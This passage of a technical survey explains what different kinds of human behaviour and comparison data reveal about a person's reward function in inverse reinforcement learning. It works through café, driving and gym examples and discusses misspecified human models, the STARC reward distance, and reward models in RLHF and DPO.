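In practice, observers see trajectories, not policies. This makes little difference with a noisy person, who sooner or later tries every action in every state they can reach. But an optimal person may never visit some of those states. Suppose somebody with Reward 1 starts every day in the café and never leaves. The observer can't see what they would do at home, so the rewards there can vary a great deal, as long as home isn't attractive enough to make the person leave. If sitting in the café gives 1 per period and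 walking home gives 0, waiting at home could give 1.1 per period, more than sitting in the café. It could not give 1.2, because being at home would then be worth 12, and leaving the café would be worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, more than the 10 from staying.

### Proving one entry

Noisy comparisons of fragments leave the least open, and the proof is short. The person follows the Bradley–Terry model with a known β, so they prefer fragment B to fragment A with probability

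P = exp(βG(B)) / (exp(βG(A)) + exp(βG(B))),

where G is the return.

Take any possible step and call its unknown reward r. Let B be the fragment that consists of this step alone, so that its return is r. Let A be the empty fragment, in which the person is in the same state and nothing happens, so that its return is 0. Since exp(0) = 1, the formula becomes P = exp(βr) / (1 + exp(βr)), and the odds P/(1 − P) are exp(βr). Taking logarithms gives

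r = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P)).

Unlimited answers determine P exactly, and therefore r, for every possible step. For example, if β is 1 and the person prefers a period in the café to nothing 73% of the time, the reward for sitting there is log(73/27) ≈ 1. The answers place no constraint on the rewards of impossible steps, because those steps never appear in a fragment that could occur.

It is odd to ask a person to compare a step with no step at all, but if the observer only compares fragments of equal length, the answers don't reveal which reward counts as zero, because adding a constant to every reward shifts all the returns equally. This is harmless in a task that never ends, but in one that can end early, the constant may determine whether prolonging the task is better, and an observer who never asks about the ending could get this wrong. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of such restrictions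 on length to future work.

Comparing each whole trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory gives the observer every return relative to the reference, but not the reference's own return. Suppose two rewards give the same returns up to a constant, and take two trajectories that follow the same route to a state the person can reach and then diverge. The shared route contributes equally to both trajectories, so any difference between the two rewards in the return after that state must be the same for both continuations. This difference depends only on the state, and it is the potential in potential shaping.

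### Why noisy comparisons reveal more

A person who makes mistakes is more informative than one who doesn't because, as with noisy behaviour, the frequency of a mistake shows how much it matters. Error-free answers show only which option is better.

However, not every kind of noise helps. Suppose a rater understands every question but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. The rater then chooses the better option 90% of the time whether it is better by 1 or by 100, so the answers reveal only the order of the options, as error-free answers would.

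Even when mistakes depend on the size of the difference in reward, the observer has to know the form of that dependence. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies raters for whom attention takes effort. In its model, the log-odds of choosing an option are α + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in reward. The default tendency α depends on the rater's prior expectations and what stands out in the question, and β is lower when the answer takes more effort to work out. Both can vary from one question to the next.

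A rate of 73% means that α + βΔ is 1. If α is 0 and β is 1, the option chosen more often is better by 1, and if β is only 0.5, it is better by 2. But if α is 2 and β is 1, Δ is −1, so the rater usually picks the worse option. Repeating the question only gives a more accurate estimate of the sum. When β is 0, the answers carry no information about Δ, though they may look like ordinary noisy answers.

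Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on the exact structure of the noise and on unlimited data. The data requirement is also demanding, because large differences rarely produce mistakes. With β = 1, a difference of 10 produces about one wrong answer in 22,000, and a difference of 15 about one in 3.3 million. An observer with a thousand answers to each question would probably see no mistakes in either case and learn only that both differences are large.

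### What error-free comparisons can still reveal

Error-free comparisons of fragments reveal more in some environments than in others. Suppose a person can have tea or coffee in each period, where tea gives a reward of 1 and coffee gives 1.9. If the discount factor is 0.9, one coffee is worth exactly as much as two teas in a row, since 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. A person who never errs is indifferent between them, and any change in the ratio of the two rewards would end that indifference. The comparisons therefore determine both rewards up to linear scaling.

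In other environments, rewards do not add up in this way. Suppose a person can drink tea at home, which gives a reward of 1, or walk to a café that is open half the time. An open café gives 3, a closed one gives 0, and the day then ends. The walk is worth 1.5 on average, so the person should go. If an open café gave 1.5 instead, the person would rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the walk would be worth only 0.75 on average, so they should stay at home. A machine that has learnt only from error-free comparisons of these outcomes therefore cannot determine which option to recommend.

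If the person's choices were noisy, the observer could tell the two cases apart by how often the person preferred the open café to tea, which would be 88% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second. The observer could also offer a lottery, asking whether the person would take an even chance of finding the café open over a guaranteed cup of tea.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, showed that error-free comparisons are much more informative if they cover every conceivable trajectory, including those that are impossible in the environment. If the discount is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all these trajectories the same way, their returns differ only in their unit and zero point, so the comparisons reveal as much as choices between lotteries.

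This works because the observer can use delays to measure rewards. Suppose the observer asks whether the person would rather have tea now or an open café after some number of empty periods, with nothing else in either case. If tea is worth 1 and the café is worth 3, the person prefers the café after ten periods, when it counts for 3 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 1.05, but prefers tea if the wait is eleven periods, when the café counts for 0.94. The observer can infer from this switch alone that the café is worth between 2.87 and 3.19 times as much as tea, and can narrow the range by asking about more complicated sequences.

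The person would have to judge impossible events, such as ten empty periods before the café opens on a day that ends after one period. Skalse and Abate note that the result can fail when the comparisons cover only possible trajectories. Their example is a tree-shaped environment, where every path ends in a state after which nothing more happens. The day with tea and an unreliable café is a small tree of this kind.

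### When the environment stays the same

For every other source in the table, including noisy demonstrations and noisy comparisons, the ambiguity is harmless if the aim is to find an optimal policy in the environment that produced the data. Infinitely many rewards fit the data, but shaping, redistribution, linear scaling and changes to unreachable steps do not change which policies are optimal.

Finding an optimal policy is often too hard in a complex environment, so a machine has to choose among imperfect ones. The reward should therefore rank imperfect policies correctly too, a requirement Skalse and colleagues left to future work. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and positive linear scaling. Boltzmann-rational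 and maximum-entropy behaviour leaves only potential shaping and redistribution undetermined, so it determines the whole ranking.

Optimal behaviour does not determine how a reward ranks other policies. The reward for getting out of the house gives −1 for each period that ends at home. A reward for someone who dislikes the walk gives −1 for going to the café, 1 for sitting there and 0 for everything else. "Go and stay" is optimal under both. Suppose a machine's training has produced only two policies, waiting at home forever and pacing back and forth. Starting from home, pacing is better under the first reward (−4.7 against −10) and worse under the second (−5.3 against 0). In their longer study of partial identifiability, Skalse and Abate prove that rewards with the same optimal policies can disagree in this way in every environment except those with one state and two actions.

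### When the environment changes

In the driving example, suppose the person can also stay at home for a reward of 0. Both rewards make driving worth 0.4, so a perfect decision-maker always drives, and a Boltzmann-rational one with β = 1 drives 60% of the time. Now suppose ice covers the road and swaps the probabilities, so that only 10% of drives end in arrival.

| | Reward for arriving | Reward for crashing | Average on a dry road | Average on ice |
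|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who dislikes crashing | 1 | −5 | 0.4 | −4.4 |
| Person who likes crashing | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

If the first row is correct, the person should stay at home. A machine that has learnt the second row will set off, and the person will lose 4.4 on average each time. No record of the person's decisions on dry roads, however long, could have ruled out the second row.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem arises for any change in transition dynamics and any function L(s, a) that assigns a number to each state and action. Some redistribution of the true reward always fits the old data perfectly and has an average reward of exactly L(s, a) in the new environment, for every state and action whose dynamics have changed.

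To see why, let x be the reward for arriving and y the reward for crashing. They have to satisfy two equations:

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.4 (to fit the old data)
0.1x + 0.9y = L (to give the chosen average on ice)

The solution is x = (0.36 − 0.1L)/0.8 and y = (0.9L − 0.04)/0.8. Setting L to −4.4 gives the first row of the table, and 3.6 gives the second. Even an average of 100 is possible, with rewards of −12.05 for arriving and 112.45 for crashing. A solution always exists because two different lists of probabilities, each adding up to 1, are never multiples of each other. The argument is simpler if the action used to have a guaranteed outcome, because the new outcome was impossible before and its reward can be anything.

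The theorem covers every source that redistribution leaves unchanged. Action values are one, because rearranging their definition gives

E[R(s, a, s′)] = Q(s, a) − γE[Q(s′, a′)],

where Q is the value and a′ is the next action. Everything on the right comes from the action values, so they determine the average reward of each action, but they contain no information about how this average divides among the outcomes. The behaviour of an optimal, Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy person follows from such values, so it can't be more informative.

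Skalse and Abate give another example, in which a machine learns on a slippery grid and then works on a dry one. On the slippery grid, the action "right" leads to the square on the right or to one of the two diagonal squares beside it, each with probability 1/3. One reward might give 1 for each of the three moves, and another −1 for moving straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. On the dry grid, "right" always leads straight to the right, so the first reward gives 1 and the second gives −1. With matching rewards for the other moves, the machine would go in opposite directions under the two rewards.

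Skalse and Abate also show that any change in the dynamics, even a small one in a single state, removes the guarantee that the learnt reward leads to an optimal policy. Their theorem assumes no limit on the size of the rewards, but a small change can do great harm only if the rewards are large. Suppose a wet road lowers the chance of arriving from 0.9 to 0.89. A reward that fits the old data and gives an average of 3.6 per drive on the wet road has to give −31.6 for arriving and 288.4 for crashing. If the observer knows that every reward lies between −5 and 5, the wet road can change the average by at most 0.1.

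Potential shaping does not cause these failures when it depends on the state that the person actually reaches. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) therefore treats shaped rewards as equivalent even after a change of dynamics. Changing the discount factor can still change the best policy, because the factor appears in the shaping term. With a discount of 0.9, shaping Reward 1 with a potential of 20 for the café gives 18 for going there, −1 for sitting, −20 for leaving and 0 for waiting at home. The best policy is still to go and stay. If the discount rises to 0.99 and these rewards stay fixed, sitting in the café for good is worth −100 and leaving is worth −20. Going there and coming straight back is worth 18 − 0.99 × 20 = −1.8, so the machine stays at home, whereas with the original Reward 1 it would go to the café.

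### What would make the reward carry over

The transfer theorem requires that the reward can depend on the next state. If the observer assumes that it depends only on the state and the action, redistribution is no longer possible, and action values determine the reward exactly. In the driving example, this assumption gives "drive" a reward of 0.4 in all conditions, so the machine also drives on ice and the person still loses 4.4. The assumption removes the ambiguity, but the inferred reward is still wrong because the person cares how the drive ends.

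Skalse and colleagues explain that this restriction usually doesn't limit someone writing a reward by hand, who can add separate states for having arrived and having crashed and attach the rewards to those. But an observer may have no data about the extra states, so leaving the next state out of the reward assumes something about the person that may be false.

Asking about outcomes is a better solution. If the person compares arriving with crashing, their noisy answers reveal a difference of 6, and the average of 0.4 then fixes the rewards at 1 and −5. More generally, noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every step except impossible ones, so the reward carries over to any new environment where those steps remain impossible. If the icy road runs beside a lake that no car could end up in before, the observer has to ask about that outcome too.

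Skalse and colleagues prove that using two data sources together leaves less open than using either alone, whenever neither source is at least as informative as the other. Their example is action values and exact returns. Action values distinguish Reward 1 from Reward 2, because sitting in the café forever is worth 10 under one and 0 under the other. They can't separate the two driving rewards. Exact returns of trajectories that start at home can, but they don't distinguish Reward 1 from Reward 2.

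Together, these two sources determine the reward of every reachable step. Apart from changes to the reward of unreachable steps, any change that leaves the returns the same is a form of shaping. To leave the action values the same as well, the shaping terms must average zero for every action, so the potential of each state must equal 0.9 times the average potential of the next state. The state whose potential is furthest from zero can satisfy this only if that potential is zero, so every potential must be zero. But such data would be hard to get from a person, who would have to put exact numbers on both their prospects and their past experiences.

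Skalse and colleagues are less optimistic about combining the more common data sources, because most of these sources leave similar ambiguities about the reward in a fixed environment. They expect more from collecting data in several environments, as Amin and Singh, and Cao and colleagues, did.

### Conditions behind the catalogue

All these results assume environments with finitely many states and actions, where the person can see which state they are in. They also assume unlimited data, so they don't show which source is best for a given number of answers. A source that leaves little open in the limit may still need far more data than a cruder one.

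The results also assume that each step has one fixed reward. If the coffee is sometimes good and sometimes bad, the data in the catalogue reveal only its average reward. The average is enough for a machine that maximises the average return, but not for one that should avoid bad outcomes.

Finally, the data must come from the process the observer assumes. Skalse and colleagues consider this unlikely, since human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

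## When the assumed model of the person is wrong (2022–2025)

The catalogue applies only if the observer's model of the person is correct. If the model is even slightly wrong, changes to the reward that would otherwise be harmless can alter what a machine should do, no matter how much data the observer has.

Suppose the person has Reward 1, a β of 1 and a discount of 0.9, and the observer gets everything right except the discount, which they take to be 0.89. With unlimited data, the observer learns that going to the café is worth 0.9 more than waiting at home, and that staying at the café is worth 1.9 more than leaving. Many rewards produce these gaps at a discount of 0.89, including this one.

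| Step | True reward | A reward that fits at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at home | 0 | 21.1 |
| Go to the café | 0 | 200 |
| Sit in the café | 1 | 0 |
| Leave the café | 0 | −179.9 |

With a discount of 0.89, going from home to the café and staying there is worth 200, while waiting one period first is worth 21.1 + 0.89 × 200 = 199.1, so the gap is 0.9 as required. A machine that plans with this reward and the person's real discount of 0.9 never goes to the café from home, because waiting at home forever is worth 21.1/0.1 = 211 and going is worth only 200. If it starts at the café, it leaves, because leaving is worth −179.9 + 0.9 × 211 = 10 and staying is worth 0.

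If the observer had assumed a discount factor of 0.9, only potential shaping at 0.9 would have remained, and that never changes the best policy. Shaping at 0.89 with a potential of this size adds 0.01 × 200 = 2 to the reward for every period that ends at home, which outweighs the person's preference for the café.

If the machine also plans with a discount of 0.89, the two errors cancel, and it goes to the café and stays there. The false model therefore predicts the person perfectly in this environment, and the mistake does harm only when someone corrects the discount or uses the reward in a different environment.

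### When a wrong model is good enough

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines when an error in the assumed model of a person is harmless. Let f be the observer's model, which maps a reward to behaviour, and let g be the process that actually produces the person's behaviour. If the true reward is R, the observer sees g(R) and infers some reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R). The user decides in advance which rewards count as equivalent, such as those with the same optimal policies or those that rank all policies the same way. The model f is robust to g if every R′ the observer could infer is equivalent to R. The definition also requires that any two rewards f maps to the same behaviour are equivalent, and that f can produce every behaviour that g produces.

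It follows that f is robust to g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R,

where t replaces each reward with an equivalent one. In other words, the person has to behave as the model predicts for somebody with an equivalent reward.

The proof is short. If the equation holds, the observer's R′ satisfies f(R′) = f(t(R)). Since f leaves only harmless ambiguity, R′ is equivalent to t(R), which is equivalent to R. Conversely, if f is robust, we can let t(R) be any reward that the observer could infer from g(R). So to find every error a model is robust to, we list the reward changes that don't matter for the intended use and work out the behaviour the model predicts after each one.

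### Temperature, discount and dynamics

A wrong temperature, or a wrong weight λ in the maximum-entropy model, multiplies every inferred difference in reward by the same factor, so the observer still gets the whole ranking right. The table shows which errors in the assumed behaviour each model tolerates.

| Assumed model | If only the optimal policy matters | If the ranking of all policies matters |
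|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | Fails even when the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Wrong temperature only |
| Maximum entropy | Wrong weight, and others with no simple description | Wrong weight only |

Replacing a reward with another that has the same optimal policies doesn't change the behaviour that the optimal model predicts. No other kind of behaviour can therefore satisfy the equation, so the optimal model tolerates no misspecification.

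Wrongly assuming the Boltzmann-rational model does less harm. Suppose someone with Reward 1 takes the best action 90% of the time, whatever is at stake. An observer who assumes a β of 1 infers a gap of log 9 ≈ 2.2 in both places, when the real gaps are 0.9 and 1.9. The inferred reward still identifies the best actions, but it misranks other behavior. Starting from home, waiting there forever and pacing back and forth both give a true return of 0. Under the inferred reward, waiting falls 22 short of the best return and pacing only 10.4, so a machine choosing between them would choose pacing even though it is no better.

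This tolerance does not extend to people who follow the maximum-entropy model, whose most frequent action may not be the best one. For example, they might favour a place with many options because they get a bonus for varying their actions.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition dynamics. The discount theorem applies to every model whose predictions are unchanged by potential shaping, in any environment where actions make a difference. The dynamics theorem applies to every model whose predictions are unchanged by redistribution. For example, an observer who thinks the road is dry when the driver knows it is wet can infer the extreme rewards from the wet-road example. Those rewards fit the data but greatly overstate the value of a drive.

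These are worst cases, and knowing more about the reward can rule them out. If the observer in the café knew that every reward lay between −5 and 5, the mismatch from a discount of 0.89 would be at most about 0.04 per period, too little to change the best policy. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a more extreme example, in which only one step has a non-zero reward. A wrong discount is then harmless, but only because it no longer affects which policies are optimal.

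### A distance that ignores harmless differences

The definition above treats a tiny error in the ranking of policies the same as a complete reversal. The researchers who proposed it expected a nearly correct discount to give nearly correct rankings, but to check this they needed a way to measure how far apart two rewards are.

The obvious measure, the ordinary distance between the lists of numbers (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), does not reflect how similarly two rewards rank policies. Reward 1 is 13.5 away from Reward 2, which ranks all policies the same way, but only 2 away from its own negative, which ranks them in the opposite order.

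Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, solved this problem by standardising both rewards before comparing them. They begin by removing shaping and redistribution. One way to do this is to choose any reference policy, calculate the value V of each state under it, and replace each reward with

E[R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)].

Averaging over the next states removes the effect of redistributing reward among them. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V by Φ, so the shaping terms cancel. The result is the advantage of each action over the reference policy.

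If the reference policy in the café is "go and stay", Rewards 1 and 2 both become −0.9 for waiting at home, −1.9 for leaving the café and 0 for the other two steps. The reward for getting out of the house becomes −1 for waiting at home, −1 for leaving the café and 0 for the other two steps.

The next step is to divide each list by its length, which removes differences in scale. For Reward 1, the length is √(0.9² + 1.9²) ≈ 2.10, so the two losses become −0.43 and −0.90. For the reward for getting out of the house, both become −0.71. The final step is to take the ordinary distance and halve it, so that it runs from 0 to 1:

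½ × √((0.71 − 0.43)² + (0.90 − 0.71)²) ≈ 0.17.

A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that ranks all policies equally is 0.5 away from any reward that doesn't. The reward that the observer learnt with a discount of 0.89 is 0.87 away from Reward 1, so it is closer to the opposite of what the person wants than to no preference.

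The distance is useful because it limits regret. Let J₁ be the expected return of a policy under the true reward R₁. Suppose a machine switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because the learnt reward R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high. Skalse and colleagues prove that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where d is the distance and U is a constant for the environment. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss relative to the full range of returns. They also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant. For any two rewards, some switch that looks acceptable under R₂ costs at least that much, so a large distance is never a false alarm. Any other distance with both properties can differ from theirs only by constant factors. In practice, the guarantee is only as good as the constant U, and a distance of 0.17 could be safe in one environment but not in another.

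In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC and for DARD, two earlier distances that remove shaping but not redistribution. EPIC has the advantage of not requiring knowledge of the transition dynamics. STARC distances can be estimated from samples, but the estimates may be poor. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90 instead of the correct 0, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. The estimates still put the test rewards in the right order.

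### Small errors measured this way

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses the STARC distance to show that, in the worst case, small errors in a model have large effects. However close the assumed discount or transition dynamics are to the true ones, the distance between the learned and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. A learner with an almost perfect model could therefore do as badly as one with a reward that makes all policies equally good.

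The third result concerns small errors in the observed behaviour, which any finite sample contains. Suppose going to the café is worth only 0.01 more than waiting at home, and β is 1. The person goes on 50.25% of days, and someone with the opposite preference goes on 49.75%. Even after 40,000 days, the observer's standard error would be a quarter of a percentage point, as large as either person's deviation from an even split. The paper proves that under any continuous behavioural model, which includes Boltzmann rationality and maximum entropy, nearly opposite rewards can produce almost identical behaviour. Requiring all rewards to have a certain size doesn't prevent this, because shaping can make a reward larger without changing behaviour.

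This third result is less worrying than it sounds, because the STARC distance divides by the strength of the preference and so does not reflect how much the person cares. Reversing a preference worth 0.01 per period makes the person only slightly worse off. The result for the discount is more serious, since the preference reversed in the café was of ordinary strength, but the reversal depended on rewards of about 200 where the true ones were 0 and 1.

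The paper concedes that its definition considers the worst case, so a single pair of rewards is enough to make a model fail. It suggests asking instead whether the error is small with high probability, given some idea of which rewards are likely. If simple rewards are likely and the learner is biased toward them, the model may only need to be robust on simple rewards.

### People whose plans change with time

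The three standard models all assume that people discount exponentially, which is probably false for most people. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t periods away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its size, so people can change their minds as an event approaches, as when someone plans to skip dessert and then eats it.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising in the next period gives −16, and the benefits in the period after that give 30. Going home at any point gives 0 and ends the episode. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before buying, so it is better than going home. But once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.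 Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

It is therefore unclear what the best policy is for this person. Skalse and Abate define three candidates, which coincide under exponential discounting:

- A resolute person keeps to the plan that looked best at the start, so they buy the membership and exercise.
- A naïve person makes the best plan at each moment without foreseeing that they will abandon it, so they buy the membership and then go home.
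- A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and never buys the membership.

From the starting point, these policies are worth 1, −1 and 0. The naïve policy is hard to defend, because the person pays, gets nothing in return, and would have rejected that outcome in advance. Choosing between the other two is harder. The resolute policy gives priority to the earlier self, but the later self has to do the exercise, and the reward function doesn't determine whose view should count. A machine that locked the gym door behind the person would serve the earlier self against the later one. Skalse and Abate leave open which of the three policies best describes real people.

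They then give each type Boltzmann noise and ask what the behaviour reveals. Their results cover environments where every episode ends, because the hyperbolic weights add up to infinity over an endless future. For naïve and sophisticated people, one free number per state remains, as with ordinary potential shaping, but the shaping now depends on how the person discounts. An example with two naïve people, both with k = 1, shows why this matters.

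| Step | Wants to get fit | Likes buying memberships |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercise | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Go home | 0 | 0 |

The person in the second column gets 1 from buying and plans to go home afterwards, so buying is worth 1 more than not buying. Exercising is worth 1 less than going home. Both gaps are the same as for the person who wants to get fit. With a β of 1, each of them buys a membership 73% of the time and then exercises 27% of the time, so we can't tell them apart however many of their choices we observe.

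Suppose a machine plans for them with an exponential discount of 0.9. For the person who wants to get fit, the full plan is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so they should exercise. The other person should buy the membership and go home, because that is worth 1 and exercising as well would reduce the total to 0.1. The observer can't tell which policy is right, even though their model of both people is perfectly accurate.

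Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost any environment where episodes end. Whatever the true reward is, some other reward produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. The one exception is when the machine's discount factor equals the weight the person gives to the next period, here 1/2. Even then, the problem still occurs in some environments, including the gym. With that discount factor, the person who wants to get fit should not buy the membership, and the other person should.

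The theorem's standard is the plan a person would make if they discounted exponentially, which people don't. If a machine only has to do what the person would do, with the same noise and changes of mind, any reward that fits their choices gives the same answer. But using the person's own discounting doesn't always solve the problem. If both people stuck to their original plans, the first would exercise and the second would not, so a machine meant to help them do that would face the same uncertainty. It would have to ask them something else, such as whether they care about being fit.

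### How accurate a model has to be

A natural response to these problems is to build better models of people. In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, an observer who knew the person's irrationality did better with some irrationalities than others, but these differences were much smaller than the harm from wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a larger one is too many steps away for them to consider. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller. An observer who knew about the short-sightedness would avoid this mistake.

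No model of human behaviour will be perfect. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. The case for better models therefore depends on whether partial improvements also improve the inferred reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a person who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. A real person is unlikely to behave this way, because someone who steers a car at exactly 3.2 degrees usually also steers at 3.1.

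The good news is a bound that holds under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once an increase in some reward has made an action less attractive, a further increase can't make it more attractive again. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, here between the person's real choices and those the model predicts for the true reward. A model that predicts people better therefore has a lower limit on its error. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself by the error in the discount or the dynamics. These bounds can be very loose. For discounts of 0.9 and 0.89 in the café, theirs allows a divergence of 3.6, while the actual divergence is about 0.00001.

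This result and the theorems about wrong discounts appear to conflict because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, because they regard identifiability as a separate question. The theorems about discounts depend on the ambiguity that this assumption removes. Suppose the observer in the café already knew that three of the four rewards were 0 and had to infer only the reward for sitting there. Assuming a discount of 0.89 instead of 0.9 would then change the estimate from 1 to about 1.01. When all four rewards were unknown, the same error allowed the reward that kept the machine at home.

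The experiments also kept the number of unknowns small. In the grid worlds, the observer had to infer only the reward for reaching the goal. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the only unknown was the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players, then gave the observer models of the player ranging from near-perfect play to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

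This is evidence that better models help, including data from people. But the series moved straight towards the right answer, whereas researchers usually correct one bias at a time and leave others in place. Inferring one number is also much easier than inferring a whole reward function. A better model of a person's mistakes should help most when the observer already knows a lot about what the person might want. In the gym example, the observer's model was exactly right, but the observer still couldn't tell someone who wanted to get fit from someone who liked buying memberships.

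## Comparisons used to train language models (2017–2026)

People usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a perfect one. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used such comparisons to train neural networks by reinforcement learning. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has since become a standard way to train language models.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a language model that has learnt to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to these choices. They usually build the reward model by replacing a language model's last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Finally, they train the language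 model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

### What the comparisons determine

These comparisons are a simple case of the trajectory comparisons in the catalogue, because each task lasts only one step, with the prompt x as the state and the answer as the action. As before, the probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model depend only on the difference in reward, which for answers A and B is r(x, A) − r(x, B). Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With a β of 1, if people choose A 73% of the time, A must score about 1 more than B. Scores of 1 and 0 have this gap, and so do scores of 101 and 100.

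Comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine the reward only up to a constant, which can differ for every prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the probability of the data unchanged, and that the difference in reward between two answers to one prompt is identifiable. Adding such a function is a form of potential shaping. Since no state follows the answer, the shaping term is minus the potential of the prompt.

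Two reward models can fit the same comparisons perfectly. For example, both might predict that people prefer A to B 73% of the time and C to D 95% of the time.

| Prompt | Answer | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a cake recipe | A | 1 | 101 |
| Request for a cake recipe | B | 0 | 100 |
| Question about headaches | C | 3 | 3 |
| Question about headaches | D | 0 | 0 |

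A developer who uses the scores to choose the best answer to each prompt will choose A and C with either reward model. The difference between the reward models also doesn't affect training a language model, because the language model has to answer whatever prompt it gets and can only improve by shifting probability between answers. Comparing two chatbots by their average scores also gives the same result with either reward model if both chatbots answer the same prompts, since each prompt's constant enters both averages equally.

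A fixed threshold is not safe, because a rule that blocks every answer scoring below 2 would block both recipes with reward model 1 and neither with reward model 2. Comparing scores across prompts fails in the same way. A developer looking for the topic where the chatbot's best answer is weakest would pick cake with reward model 1 and headaches with reward model 2. Real reward models probably don't have offsets as large as 100, because the same network scores every prompt, but any offset they have comes from the network, not the raters.

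Liu and colleagues advise developers either to add a normalisation or to use the scores only for relative comparisons. A common normalisation makes the average score zero for each prompt. This gives a score threshold a definite meaning, but a prompt with ten excellent answers then looks the same as one with ten terrible answers. To compare prompts, the developer could ask people to rate every answer against a fixed reply, such as a refusal to help. Like the economists' reference action, this works only if the reply is equally good for every prompt, but refusing to give a cake recipe is presumably worse than refusing to help someone hurt themselves.

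### Training without a separate reward model

Developers usually train a language model to maximise its average score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy multiplied by a weight, λ.

The best policy for this objective has a simple formula. If π_ref is the reference policy, then

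π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where y is the answer and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this formula to train a language model on comparisons directly. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x).

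The last term is hard to calculate because Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers. But it is the same for every answer to the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. In that difference, the term cancels:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = λ log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − λ log(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)).

The developer can therefore put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the policy until it predicts people's choices. This shortcut depends on the same unknown constant for each prompt that makes thresholds unreliable.

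Suppose A and B are the only answers to the cake prompt, the reference policy gives each with probability ½, and λ is 0.5. A reward gap of 1 means the trained policy must give A about 7.4 times as often as B (because e² ≈ 7.4), so A gets 88% and B gets 12%. The formula without its last term assigns A a reward of 0.5 × log(0.88/0.5) ≈ 0.28 and B a reward of −0.72. These rewards differ by 1, as do scores of 1 and 0 or 101 and 100.

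Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same comparisons and lead to the same best policy. Under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards contains one that a policy can represent in this way, the one for which Z(x) is 1. The method therefore doesn't restrict which preferences a developer can represent. It still sets the zero point by convention, giving a reward of zero to any answer whose probability training has not changed.

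The scale causes little trouble either, because a developer can cancel the effect of a wrong β by rescaling λ. Developers often choose λ by trial and error, so they can make this correction without knowing β.

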